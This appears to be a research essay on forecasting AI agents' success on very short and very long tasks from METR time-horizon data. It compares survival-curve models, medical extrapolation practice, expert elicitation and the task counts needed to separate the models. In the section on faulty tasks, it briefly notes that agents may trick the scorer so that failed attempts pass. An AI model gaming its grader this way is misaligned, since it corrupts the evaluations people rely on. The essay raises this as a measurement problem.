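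Choosing the right curve didn't always give accurate estimates either. When the truth for pembrolizumab was a generalised gamma, BIC identified it in 92% of simulations, but its estimates were within 10% of the truth only 26% of the time. Wider families may have this problem because extra parameters can be very hard to estimate from early data. With complete follow-up, choosing by fit statistics gave nearly unbiased estimates in all 12 scenarios.

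The same researchers tested averaging on the same simulations in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging* (2021). They tried BIC weights, equal weights on all eight curves, and equal weights on only the curves whose AIC (a similar score with a smaller penalty) or BIC was close to the best. They objected to BIC weights because a lead of only five points gives the better of two models 92.4% of the weight.

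In every scenario, the best averaging method had a mean squared error at least as low as that of the best method for choosing one curve, and usually lower. But averaging did not consistently increase the share of estimates within 10% of the true value, which rose in four scenarios, fell in four and hardly changed in four. Weighting all eight curves equally gave the lowest squared error in six scenarios, while BIC weights never did. The comparison slightly favors averaging because it uses the best of eight averaging methods but the best of only three selection methods.

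Averaging did better after Gallacher and colleagues removed implausible curves. Equal weights on the remaining curves gave the lowest squared error in nine scenarios. But they counted a curve as plausible if its estimate was within 25% of the true answer, as a stand-in for the clinical evidence and expert opinion available in real appraisals. Nobody forecasting 99% horizons has a comparable check. When the researchers based the check on an answer that was 10% too high or too low, averaging still did at least as well as selection in the Weibull and generalised gamma scenarios, but worse in the exponential ones.

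NICE's technical guidance emphasizes plausibility more than averaging. Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, notes that fit statistics don't measure how well a curve predicts survival after a trial ends. If a patient registry shows 10% survival at five years, for example, curves that predict 0% or 40% may be inappropriate however well they fit the trial. Latimer treats fitting alternative curves as a way to test how much a result depends on the chosen model.

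In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) simulated three years of data in which the risk of death from the disease followed a Weibull hazard, with hidden differences between patients, and the risk of death from other causes rose with age. Several curves fitted the three years well. Over 40 years, the two with the best AIC were the least accurate, and the Weibull, which had the worst AIC, was the most accurate but still far off. Under every fitted curve, patients eventually became less likely to die than healthy people of the same age, so Rutherford and colleagues rejected them all. An average of the curves would have had the same defect.

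In medicine, an analyst can often correct this by adding the death rate of the general population. Agents have no equivalent. Human failure rates don't set a lower limit for them, because an agent can become more reliable than a person. *Blended Survival Curves* (Che, Green and Baio, 2022) instead mixes a flexible curve fitted to the trial with a second curve that expresses assumptions about long-term survival. A forecaster could similarly use Nguyen and Fithian's spline where METR has plenty of tasks and an openly assumed curve elsewhere.

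The medical results also concern a quantity that is easier to average. Mean survival is the area under a survival curve, so averaging the means of several curves gives the same answer as averaging the curves and then taking the mean. That isn't true of 99% horizons, as the one-hour agent shows. Trials follow each patient over time, whereas METR compares results on different tasks. Both of Gallacher's studies included the true curve among the eight candidates, but a forecaster of AI agents can't assume that the true curve is among the candidates.

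The evidence from medicine gives good reason to distrust a curve chosen only because it fits best. It supports averaging less strongly, because much of the benefit came after a plausibility check that used the true answer.

### Reporting the disagreement

Rutherford and colleagues recommend presenting models that cover a range of plausible assumptions about the long term. For agents, this would mean publishing each model's prediction next to any average, so that readers can apply their own weights. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how to obtain experts' judgements about long-term survival when extrapolations diverge.

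A shorter option is to give an envelope, the range from the lowest prediction to the highest. The one-hour agent's 99% horizon would then be 3 to 52 seconds. An envelope needs no weights, but it isn't a confidence interval, and one badly chosen curve can make it much wider.

Someone who has to act can also decide by comparing the costs of being wrong. Suppose a company saves $1 whenever the one-hour agent completes a short task and loses $99 whenever it fails. Delegating makes money on average if the success rate is above 99%. A company that gives the three curves equal weight should therefore delegate tasks of up to ten seconds. It should use the averaged success rate because its total profit is the sum of its gains and losses on individual tasks. If a single bad month of failures could bankrupt the company, it should give the Weibull more weight and delegate only tasks of up to three seconds.

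A rule other than averaging may be better when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose an evaluator requires extra safeguards once an agent has a 1% chance of completing a 100-hour task. The average of 0.7% is below the threshold, but with equal weights there is a one-in-three chance that the true rate is 2.1%, more than twice the threshold. If the safeguards are a small burden and missing a danger would be very harmful, the evaluator should require them anyway.

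## Where prior weights should come from

The logistic and the Weibull fit METR's data about equally well, so an average of the curves depends mainly on the forecaster's prior weights. Depending on those weights, the one-hour agent's predicted chance of completing a 100-hour task can range from practically zero to 2.1%.

### Equal weights and simplicity

Equal weights need no special knowledge, and they leave a forecaster little room to tilt the result. They also did better than BIC weights in Gallacher and colleagues' medical simulations. But equal weights on the curves still imply specific beliefs about agents. Giving the exponential a third of the weight means accepting a one-in-three chance that an agent completes only about one in a thousand tasks ten times as long as its horizon. A forecaster who finds that success rate far too low has knowledge that equal weights leave out.

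Ord originally chose the constant hazard as his default because it is simple. Simple models have the advantage of making definite predictions that data can contradict, such as the exponential's fixed ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons.

However, people can disagree about which model is simplest. Hilton's model, in which the hardest step decides the outcome, gives a success rate of h/(h + t). Like the exponential, it has only one parameter, h. On a task ten horizons long, it predicts 9% success, while the exponential predicts 0.1%. BIC already penalizes each parameter, so a forecaster who uses BIC and also gives simpler curves a higher prior weight may be counting simplicity twice.

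### Mechanisms and borrowed records

A good account of how agents fail would be the best guide to very long tasks, because it would give a reason to expect the success curve to keep its shape where nobody has data. This is roughly why Hamilton finds the Weibull more natural, and Ord slightly favors it as "more plausible ex ante". But Zhao showed that very different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

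The argument for the Weibull can also support the logistic, because Weibull curves for tasks of varying difficulty can average out to a logistic. So someone who believes that the Weibull describes single tasks and that tasks vary a lot in difficulty should put considerable weight on the logistic when predicting average success.

Records from other fields can show what happens beyond the range of one's own data. Medical researchers often use patient registries, which cover many more years than a trial, but even in medicine the method has limits. *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results* (2019) describes an analysis in which the standard curves couldn't fit both the trial and an American cancer registry, so the researchers used a flexible spline instead.

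Survival under a new treatment can also follow a different pattern from survival under older ones. *Estimating Long-Term Survival for Patients with Relapsed or Refractory Large B-Cell Lymphoma* (Bansal, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) examines CAR-T therapy, which uses a patient's own modified immune cells to attack a cancer. Some patients stayed in remission and others got worse quickly. Standard curves may underestimate survival in such a group because they assume the same death rate for everyone. Records from older treatments could easily not show this split.

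The closest records for AI agents are those of people and earlier agents. People's success falls more slowly with task length than agents' does, perhaps because people correct more of their errors, so their curve may not apply to agents. An earlier agent with a 15-minute horizon has been tested on tasks ten times as long as its horizon. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes, so the earlier agent's curve may have a different shape from that of an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

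### What to ask experts

People who read agents' transcripts, or give agents work every day, know things that METR's pass/fail results don't record. Expert elicitation turns such knowledge into probability distributions. Its main weakness is that experts tend to be overconfident.

Asking experts for κ would be a mistake. Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, point out that people find it much harder to judge the parameters of a Weibull distribution than to judge survival itself. Oakley and colleagues add that the approach is circular, because the analyst has to choose a family of curves before asking about its parameters. Asking which model is true has a similar problem, since an expert on agents may know nothing about survival analysis.

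A better question is about something people could in principle count. For example, "This agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. If it attempted 100 of the 160-hour tasks from the same pool, once each, how many would it complete?" The question has to specify the pool of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, because both affect the answer.

Oakley and colleagues recommend asking about a point well beyond the data, where the plausible curves diverge but their predictions aren't all close to zero. Ten times the horizon is a reasonable choice. At twice the horizon, the logistic and the Weibull differ by only about one percentage point, and at 100 times the horizon even the logistic predicts just 2%.

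### From an answer to weights

Suppose an expert's answer to the question is a bell curve centered on 12%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each curve's new weight is proportional to

old weight × exp(−(S − m)² / (2s²))

where S is the curve's prediction, m is the center of the expert's answer and s is its standard deviation. The exponential term, called the factor below, is larger when the prediction is closer to the expert's answer. The old weights here are equal.

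| Curve | Predicted success at ten horizons | Standard deviations from 12% | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 12.8% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.3% | 1.4 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Exponential | 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1% |

The factors add up to 1.36, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

With these weights, the one-hour agent's predicted chance of completing a 100-hour task rises from 0.7% to 1.5%. Its 99% horizon hardly changes, falling from ten seconds to nine, because the exponential and the Weibull both lose weight and the effects of those two losses nearly cancel out on very short tasks. A forecaster who cares about reliability should therefore ask a separate question about short tasks.

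A less certain expert changes the weights less.

| Expert's answer | Logistic | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, standard deviation 4 points | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 12%, standard deviation 8 points | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| 12%, standard deviation 20 points | 36% | 34% | 30% |

The shape of the expert's distribution matters too. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points gives about a 7% chance of a success rate below zero, which is impossible. A beta distribution stays between 0% and 100%. With the same mean of 12% and the same standard deviation, it gives weights of 41%, 56% and 3%, so the Weibull overtakes the logistic, because the beta distribution is lopsided, with its peak near 6%. An expert who has given only a mean and a spread hasn't said which shape is right.

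The calculation also treats the curves' shapes as known. With κ = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the Weibull predicts only 0.4% success at ten horizons, and the first expert's answer would nearly rule that model out. A fuller calculation would average over plausible values of β and κ.

### The SHELF protocol

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a procedure for getting a distribution from a group of experts. Oakley and colleagues adapted it for survival curves as follows.

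1. A facilitator recruits the experts, gives them all the same summary of the evidence and trains them. The training includes a practice question based on real data, with the later results hidden until everyone has answered.
2. Each expert works alone. They first give the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, then a median, then the quartiles. These five numbers mark out four intervals, and an expert who would rather bet on one interval than another should adjust the numbers.
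3. The group discusses what might raise or lower the hazard beyond the range of the data.
4. The facilitator shows everyone's answers next to the range that a constant hazard would imply. Experts whose answers go outside that range have to confirm that they think the hazard could plausibly rise or fall.
5. Experts can revise their answers. They then debate the serious disagreements, such as when one person's upper quartile is above another's highest plausible value.
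6. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to believe it themselves.
7. The facilitator fits a distribution and reads back some of its extreme values, and the group accepts or adjusts it.

The last step would catch the problem with the beta distribution, because the experts would see which shape the facilitator had chosen.

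The fourth step needs a change for AI agents. If some tasks are much easier than others, an agent can succeed on long tasks more often than predicted even if its hazard is constant within each task. The facilitator should therefore ask how tasks differ as well as how the agent fails.

The procedure is slow. Oakley and colleagues allow around three months to recruit experts and find a date. At the recent pace, the best agents' horizons would nearly double in that time. Questions about multiples of the horizon go out of date more slowly than questions about a fixed number of hours.

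### Scoring the experts

SHELF relies on discussion to correct bad judgements. Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests the experts instead. Besides the real question, they answer calibration questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each, they give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. For example, an accurate expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer about once in ten questions, and would miss five or more times in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. Informativeness is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives more weight to experts with a higher product, and some experts get no weight.

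*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. When the researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance weights gave narrower but somewhat less accurate distributions than equal weights.

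The test can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight under at least one selection of calibration questions. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the selection.

Weights matter most when experts disagree. Suppose expert A gives the earlier answer of 12% with a standard deviation of 4 points, while expert B says 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two common ways to combine them are a linear pool, which averages the two distributions, and a logarithmic pool, which takes their geometric mean and so gives little probability to anything that either expert considers very unlikely.

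| Source of the weights | Logistic | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Expert B | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Linear pool | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1% | 82% | 17% |

The linear pool brings the forecaster almost back to equal weights. The logarithmic pool gives the Weibull much more weight than the other models, though it was neither expert's first choice. If Cooke's method gave A nine times as much weight as B, the linear pool's weights would be 66%, 28% and 6%.

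For agents, METR could write calibration questions from results it has measured but not published, such as how many tasks longer than eight hours a new agent completed. These questions would test whether experts can judge success on long tasks, which is closer to the real question than general knowledge about AI.

### What cancer specialists changed

*Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (Cope, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) used a version of SHELF to estimate survival with tisagenlecleucel, a CAR-T therapy. The ELIANA trial had followed children and young adults with leukemia for a year and a half. Seven specialists estimated what share of the patients would be alive after two, three, four and five years.

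A Weibull curve and a Gompertz curve fitted the trial data almost equally well, scoring 22.77 and 22.84 on a measure similar to BIC. The Gompertz hazard rises or falls by a constant percentage per unit of time. After giving their own estimates, the specialists saw both curves and unanimously chose the Gompertz as the view an impartial observer would hold. Adding their estimates to the trial data made the Gompertz forecast more precise but barely changed its central values.

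The forecast has held up well so far.

| Years after treatment | Forecast survival | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 55% or 62.4% |

The two-year result comes from the longer ELIANA trial follow-up that Cope and colleagues compared with their forecast, and the three-year result comes from *CAR-T Cell Therapies in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*. Novartis (2022), which makes the drug and paid for the elicitation study, reported five-year survival of 55%. A later analysis, described in CancerNetwork's *Tisagenlecleucel Shows Durable Efficacy in Pediatric/Young Adult ALL*, gives 55.0% if researchers stop counting patients at transplant and 62.4% if they don't.

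This is encouraging, but the specialists' numbers account for only part of the success. The Gompertz curve gave similar central values without them, and even with them its 95% interval at five years ran from 24.5% to 80.5%. The specialists probably helped more by choosing between two curves that the data couldn't separate. AI forecasters face the same kind of choice, but a single trial can't show how often experts make it well.

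Cooney and White reanalysed the same trial with longer follow-up. They combined the trial data with the specialists' answers for years four and five, using a formula like the one in the worked example to penalize curves that disagreed with the specialists. The exponential scored best of eight curves on the trial data alone, but adding the answers moved it to fourth and put the log-logistic first. This happened because the specialists thought high long-term survival was plausible, and the exponential's constant hazard makes such survival hard to produce.

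This change wasn't decisive. All the scores were within three points of each other, and the pooled answer for year four had a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. When experts are this uncertain, their answers can make some curves slightly more plausible but can't single one out.

Cooney and White also simulated experts who were wrong. When the fitted curve and the true curve were both Weibulls, adding an expert's answer generally improved the forecast if the answer was within 25% of the true survival rate. When the fitted curve had the wrong form, an answer 40% too low still helped. If the true success rate at ten horizons were 12%, an expert who was off by 25% would answer 9% or 15%. The logistic and the Weibull differ by a factor of two there, so an expert on AI would need to be fairly accurate to help.

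### The record of AI forecasters

In published forecasts, AI experts mostly predict how fast horizons will grow, which takes a different skill from judging the shape of a success curve. These forecasts are still the best available evidence of how well experts understand METR's measurements.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40 hours between her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she considered 24 hours much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

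The frontier reached about 40 hours in November, at the edge of her January range. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent pace, so her March guess will probably be too high. METR changed its tasks, so both comparisons are rough. But her best guess rose more than fourfold in seven weeks, which suggests that even someone who works at METR should give a wide range.

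The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much larger panel, including superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

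On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had published in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have implied 7.6 hours by the end of the year.

The median expert also gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the frontier 50% horizon of 40 hours in November already implies an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours.

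These errors don't show that experts would misjudge success at ten horizons, because an expert can underestimate how quickly agents improve and still know how well a given agent does on longer tasks. The institute could easily test this by asking the same people for both the 50% and the 80% horizon, since the ratio between the two gives the slope they expect. Published elicitations about agents seem to cover horizons and dates but not the choice between these failure models.

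### Shared information and double counting

Ten experts who have all studied METR's charts don't provide ten independent opinions. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.7, averaging ten experts' answers is only as informative as averaging 1.4 independent ones, and adding more experts hardly helps. If each of the ten answers 12% with a standard deviation of 4 points, either pooling formula keeps the logistic's weight at 72%. Multiplying the answers together as if they were independent would raise it to over 99.9%.

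A forecaster can also count the same data twice. Oakley and colleagues warn that an expert who knows the data has already used them to form an answer. Suppose the logistic's BIC were 2 points lower than the Weibull's. Updating the expert's weights of 72% and 27% on that difference would raise the odds for the logistic from 2.7:1 to 7.3:1. If the expert had already taken the fit into account, 7.3:1 would be too high. Hamilton's BIC scores are nearly tied, so this error is small there.

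Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, is a bigger concern. METR publishes logistic curves, so an expert who reads an answer off one of its charts will say something close to 12.8%. The update will then give the logistic model more weight, even though the expert's answer came from a logistic curve. Oakley and colleagues would exclude experts who have already seen extrapolations from models, where feasible. In AI, this would probably rule out most of the most knowledgeable people. A facilitator could instead ask experts to base their answers on runs they have read and to explain what stopped the agent in each one.

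Many of Cooke's experts failed the accuracy test, so the forecaster should also allow for overconfidence. If people who state a standard deviation of 4 points typically make errors twice that size, the fair weights for the expert in the worked example are 47%, 37% and 16% instead of 72%, 27% and 1%. The more even weights are safer to use until someone has tested AI experts on calibration questions about long tasks.

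## Which data would separate the accounts

To choose the curve that predicts an agent's success on very short or very long tasks, a forecaster needs results from many different tasks, because a success curve is an average over tasks. One attempt at each provides most of the information. To learn whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, the forecaster needs repeated attempts at the same tasks, with a record of when each attempt goes wrong.

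### Testing where the curves disagree

William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed in 1965 that someone choosing between two models should run the next experiment where the models' predictions differ most. Adjusting a wrong model's parameters can often hide a difference, so Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed in 1975 that the experiment should go where the predictions still differ after the wrong model has been fitted as closely as possible. For AI agents, cost also matters, because timing a long task is far more expensive than timing a short one.

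Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the candidates are a logistic with β = 0.83 and a Weibull with κ = 0.6. The evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the logistic if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the Weibull is right. If the logistic predicts a success rate of p and the Weibull predicts q, the number of independent tasks needed is about

n = [(1.96 · √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

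On tasks ten horizons long, p is 0.128 and q is 0.063. The numerator is 0.86 and the denominator is 0.065, so the fraction is 13.2 and its square is about 175. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths. Its last column shows the time experts would need to complete each task once.

| Human time | Share of the horizon | Logistic | Weibull | Tasks needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
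| 58 seconds | 1/1,000 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 650 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 1/100 | 98% | 96% | 440 | 70 |
| 1.6 hours | 1/10 | 87% | 84% | 940 | 1,500 |
| 48 hours | 3 | 29% | 26% | 2,700 | 130,000 |
| 160 hours | 10 | 13% | 6% | 175 | 28,000 |
| 480 hours | 30 | 6% | 0.5% | 100 | 48,000 |

Among long tasks, those ten horizons long require close to the fewest total hours to distinguish the curves. Shorter tasks barely distinguish them, and longer ones add more time than the smaller sample saves. Even at ten horizons, the work would take 28,000 hours, or about 14 years full-time.

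The real figure would be higher, because METR uses only the times of people who succeed, and many attempts at long tasks fail. If one in five attempts at 160-hour tasks succeeded, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, timing the tasks would take 140,000 hours.

The one-minute tasks seem to require less work by comparison. With 650 of them, the logistic predicts about two failures and the Weibull about seven. The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare. Exact calculations put the number of tasks needed between about 600 and 830, depending on whether the test checks only for too many failures or also for too few.

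The earlier estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tasks was for much rarer failures. By the same formula, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.04% would take about 15,000 tasks. The one-minute comparison needs far fewer because its failure rates are higher, around 0.3% and 1.1%.

### What the short tasks leave open

Atkinson and Fedorov's refinement matters here because the figure of 650 tasks is valid only if the evaluator already knows β. A logistic with β = 0.65 also predicts 1.1% failures on one-minute tasks. If seven of the 650 tasks fail, that flatter logistic fits the result as well as the Weibull does.

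Testing agents on tasks of other lengths could distinguish the flatter logistic from the Weibull, but it would take a lot of expert time. On 1.6-hour tasks, the logistic predicts 82% success and the Weibull 84%, so telling them apart would take about 2,300 more tasks and 3,600 expert hours.

The ten-horizon test costs much more but is more decisive, because the logistic can't match the Weibull there without noticeably changing its predictions for shorter tasks. To match the Weibull's predicted success rate of 6% at ten horizons, the logistic would need a β of 1.17, which would raise its predicted success rate on 1.6-hour tasks from 84% to 94%. About 66 tasks of that length would be enough to detect the difference.

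Results on short tasks also can't show how agents perform on long ones. A company interested in 99% reliability should collect data on short tasks, while an evaluator worried about rare successes on month-long projects needs data on long ones.

A reliability ceiling complicates the short test further. An agent that follows the logistic model but also fails one task in 200 at random would fail 0.8% of one-minute tasks, which is closer to the Weibull model's 1.1% than to the plain logistic's 0.3%. Six-second tasks help distinguish the logistic with a ceiling from the Weibull, because the failure rate stays at about 0.5% with the ceiling but falls below 0.3% under the Weibull. The comparison would still take about 4,800 tasks.

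The exponential model is much easier to test. It predicts one success in a thousand on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, so the chance of any success among 25 such tasks is only 2%, compared with 80% under the Weibull model. Timing each of those 25 tasks once would take 4,000 hours.

Evaluators could also save money by testing a weaker agent. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a task ten horizons long takes ten hours, so timing 175 of them takes 1,750 hours instead of 28,000. METR's TH1.1 suite already has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The result would give some evidence about the tail, but it would apply to stronger agents only if the curve keeps its shape as agents improve.

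### Faulty tasks and shared families

All these sample sizes assume flawless, independent tasks. On one-minute tasks, the logistic and the Weibull differ by only five failures in 650, so five wrong answer keys would make an agent that follows the logistic look like one that follows the Weibull.

If the evaluator knew that exactly 1% of the tasks were broken, the test would still work, but it would need about 2,000 tasks instead of 650. If the share is unknown, adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't help. According to METR, very short tasks are also harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. So the ten expert hours in the table are a small part of the work required, most of which would be checking the tasks.

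Long tasks have the opposite weakness, in that false passes distort the comparison more than impossible tasks do. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, both models' predictions fall, and the number needed to tell the models apart rises only from 175 to about 200. But if agents can trick the scorer and 5% of failed attempts wrongly pass, an agent that follows the Weibull scores 11% on tasks ten times its horizon, close to the 13% that the logistic predicts.

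Errors in the human times can also look like a fat tail. Suppose the guesses for the longest tasks were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, while all the other times were right. Tasks listed at 160 hours would then take people about 70, and the Weibull agent would complete 19% of them. An evaluator who trusted the guesses would wrongly reject the Weibull model, so the expensive timing can't be skipped.

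Related tasks add less information than their number suggests. If each family has m tasks and the results of any two tasks in a family have a correlation of r, the number of tasks needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r

TH1.1 averages about three tasks per family. If outcomes within a family had a correlation of 0.3, a value used only for illustration, the evaluator would need 1.6 times as many tasks as if outcomes were independent. That would be about 1,040 one-minute tasks or 280 tasks of 160 hours.

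The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* shows how the effect of a shared topic can be mistaken for an effect of task length. METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of those between one and two hours but on none of the six between two and four, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic probably avoided training the model on such problems for safety reasons. If so, the drop reflects the model's weakness at hacking more than the length of the tasks, and repeating the same six tasks wouldn't separate the two effects.

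### METR's ceiling and its longer suite

The existing suite's tasks are too short to separate the models for the strongest agents. The longest take about 30 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable for agents with horizons above 16 hours. For an agent at that limit, a 30-hour task is less than twice its horizon, and the logistic model predicts 37.2% success while the Weibull predicts 36.4%. Distinguishing the two would take about 27,000 tasks.

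METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR must build much longer ones. In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues would manage to create enough similar new software tasks to measure agents' true horizons.

The longer tasks in the November 2026 update have "estimated" human times, according to Newsroom America. These estimates are enough to test whether agents can do such work at all, but they make the tail of the curve harder to interpret, for the reason given above.

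The new tasks also differ in kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks help show whether agents can do research. But if the longest tasks in a suite are also the most open-ended, agents may fail more often on them because of poor judgement. An analyst who looks only at length would then see a thin tail and favour the Weibull. A fair test would compare short and long tasks of the same kind.

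Diagnostics can catch some of these problems. Kinniment and colleagues include appendices on estimating difficulty, timing people and checking the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. They found that difficulty levels off for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. If it also levels off between 40 and 400 hours, agents will do surprisingly well on the longest tasks because of the tasks' difficulty, not the logistic's fat tail.

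The long test also takes more time as agents improve. With the frontier horizon at about a 40-hour working week, tasks ten horizons long take 400 hours each, and timing 175 of them once would take 70,000 hours. That total doubles whenever the horizon does, currently about every 3.6 months. The short test becomes slightly easier to design as the horizon grows, because its tasks can be longer: a thousandth of a 40-hour horizon is more than two minutes.

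### Checkpoints

None of this would show how an agent fails. Repeated attempts would help, but only if a long task starts like a short one.

Evaluators can test that assumption with a checkpoint, a fixed point in a task at which they record whether the work is still correct. In the earlier example of two accounts with identical final results, 90% of runs are still correct one hour into a three-hour task if the hazard rises during the work, and 74% if long tasks are riskier from the start. About 46 independent tasks with a checkpoint at one hour would distinguish the two accounts, with the same error rates as before.

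Evaluators can use checkpoints to compare, within tasks of a single length, the chance that an agent gets through the whole task with the chance that it gets through the first half on both of two attempts. Zhao used this comparison to show that the hazard rose during Qwen3-8B's runs. The comparison doesn't involve tasks of other lengths, so it needs no assumption about how longer tasks begin.

The other way is to give an agent the same task at two lengths and compare its success on the part they share. Zhao shows that this comparison allows an exact test. If the extra length doesn't affect success on the shared part, the longer version of any given task is as likely to come out ahead as the shorter one. The analyst can therefore flip the signs of the observed differences at random many times and count how often the average is as large as the real one. Because each task is compared with itself,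 differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

This test also needs no human times. The most expensive part of testing the success curve disappears.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four experiments of this kind on a simple arithmetic task. The model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients, a and b. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in list a and adds the next entry in list b. It must report every result, and all results are between 0 and 9. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and coefficients.

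Each experiment used 100 new tasks, and the model attempted every task eight times at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses before seeing the results but didn't put them in an outside registry, so readers have to rely on Zhao's dated records.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had only those steps, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48. Its success rate on those 24 steps was higher in the shorter version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher in the longer version for 17, and the same in both for 18.

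The gap appeared in all four experiments.

| Model and experiment | Shared steps | Full length | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first | 24 | 48 | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, second, same settings | 24 | 48 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, second, developer's recommended settings | 24 | 48 | 12.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, third | 24 | 48 | 9.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, fourth | 48 | 96 | 31.5 points |

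Zhao used longer tasks for gpt-oss-20b because it made almost no mistakes on the first 24 steps, so its larger gap doesn't show that it is more sensitive to length than Qwen3-8B at the same length. In 69 of its 800 runs on the 96-step tasks, gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer, and Zhao counted these as failures. Counting them all as correct would still leave a gap of almost 23 points.

So for this task, the assumption that a long task starts like a short one is false. But the hazard also rose during runs of a fixed length, so neither explanation is enough alone. On Qwen3-8B, statistical methods that used only final results exaggerated the rise. In one comparison, the same method estimated the within-task shape k at 7.5 from final results and 4.2 from checkpoints inside the long runs. Zhao warns against relying on the size of that difference, because the method tended to overestimate k in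 trials on artificial data. The direction is more trustworthy, because a gap this clear appeared in only one of 240 simulations where long tasks did start like short ones.

### How much came from the longer input

A 48-step task requires models to produce more answers and read longer lists than a 24-step one. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. This required an extra sentence in the instructions, so Zhao also tested the short task with that sentence added.

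| Change, in order | Drop for Qwen3-8B | Drop for gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence to the short task | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Lengthen the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Ask for all the steps, without the sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

(A negative drop means that accuracy improved. The second column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

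The longer lists account for more than the entire effect on Qwen3-8B and for about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B they added 144 tokens, far less text than usually hurts a language model's performance. Asking for more steps had a clear effect on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-8B.

One explanation is that models lose their place in a longer list. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, 74 of the 100 first errors between steps 19 and 24 of the long task matched the result of reading a coefficient one or two places away. Many wrong answers would match by chance, because each step has only ten possible results. In a larger set of errors, 68% matched a coefficient one or two places away, compared with 38% for one five or six places away. The model probably does misread the lists, though less often than the first figure suggests. Longer lists also made it write 1.42 times as much, so the extra reasoning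 may have caused some of the errors.

Dependence between steps can't be the whole explanation either. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B separate sums that didn't use earlier answers, and it still scored 3.6 percentage points lower on the first 24 when the list had 48. It's unclear whether chaining the steps makes the effect worse. The drop was larger for chains in percentage points but smaller in odds, because the model got almost every separate sum right in the short version.

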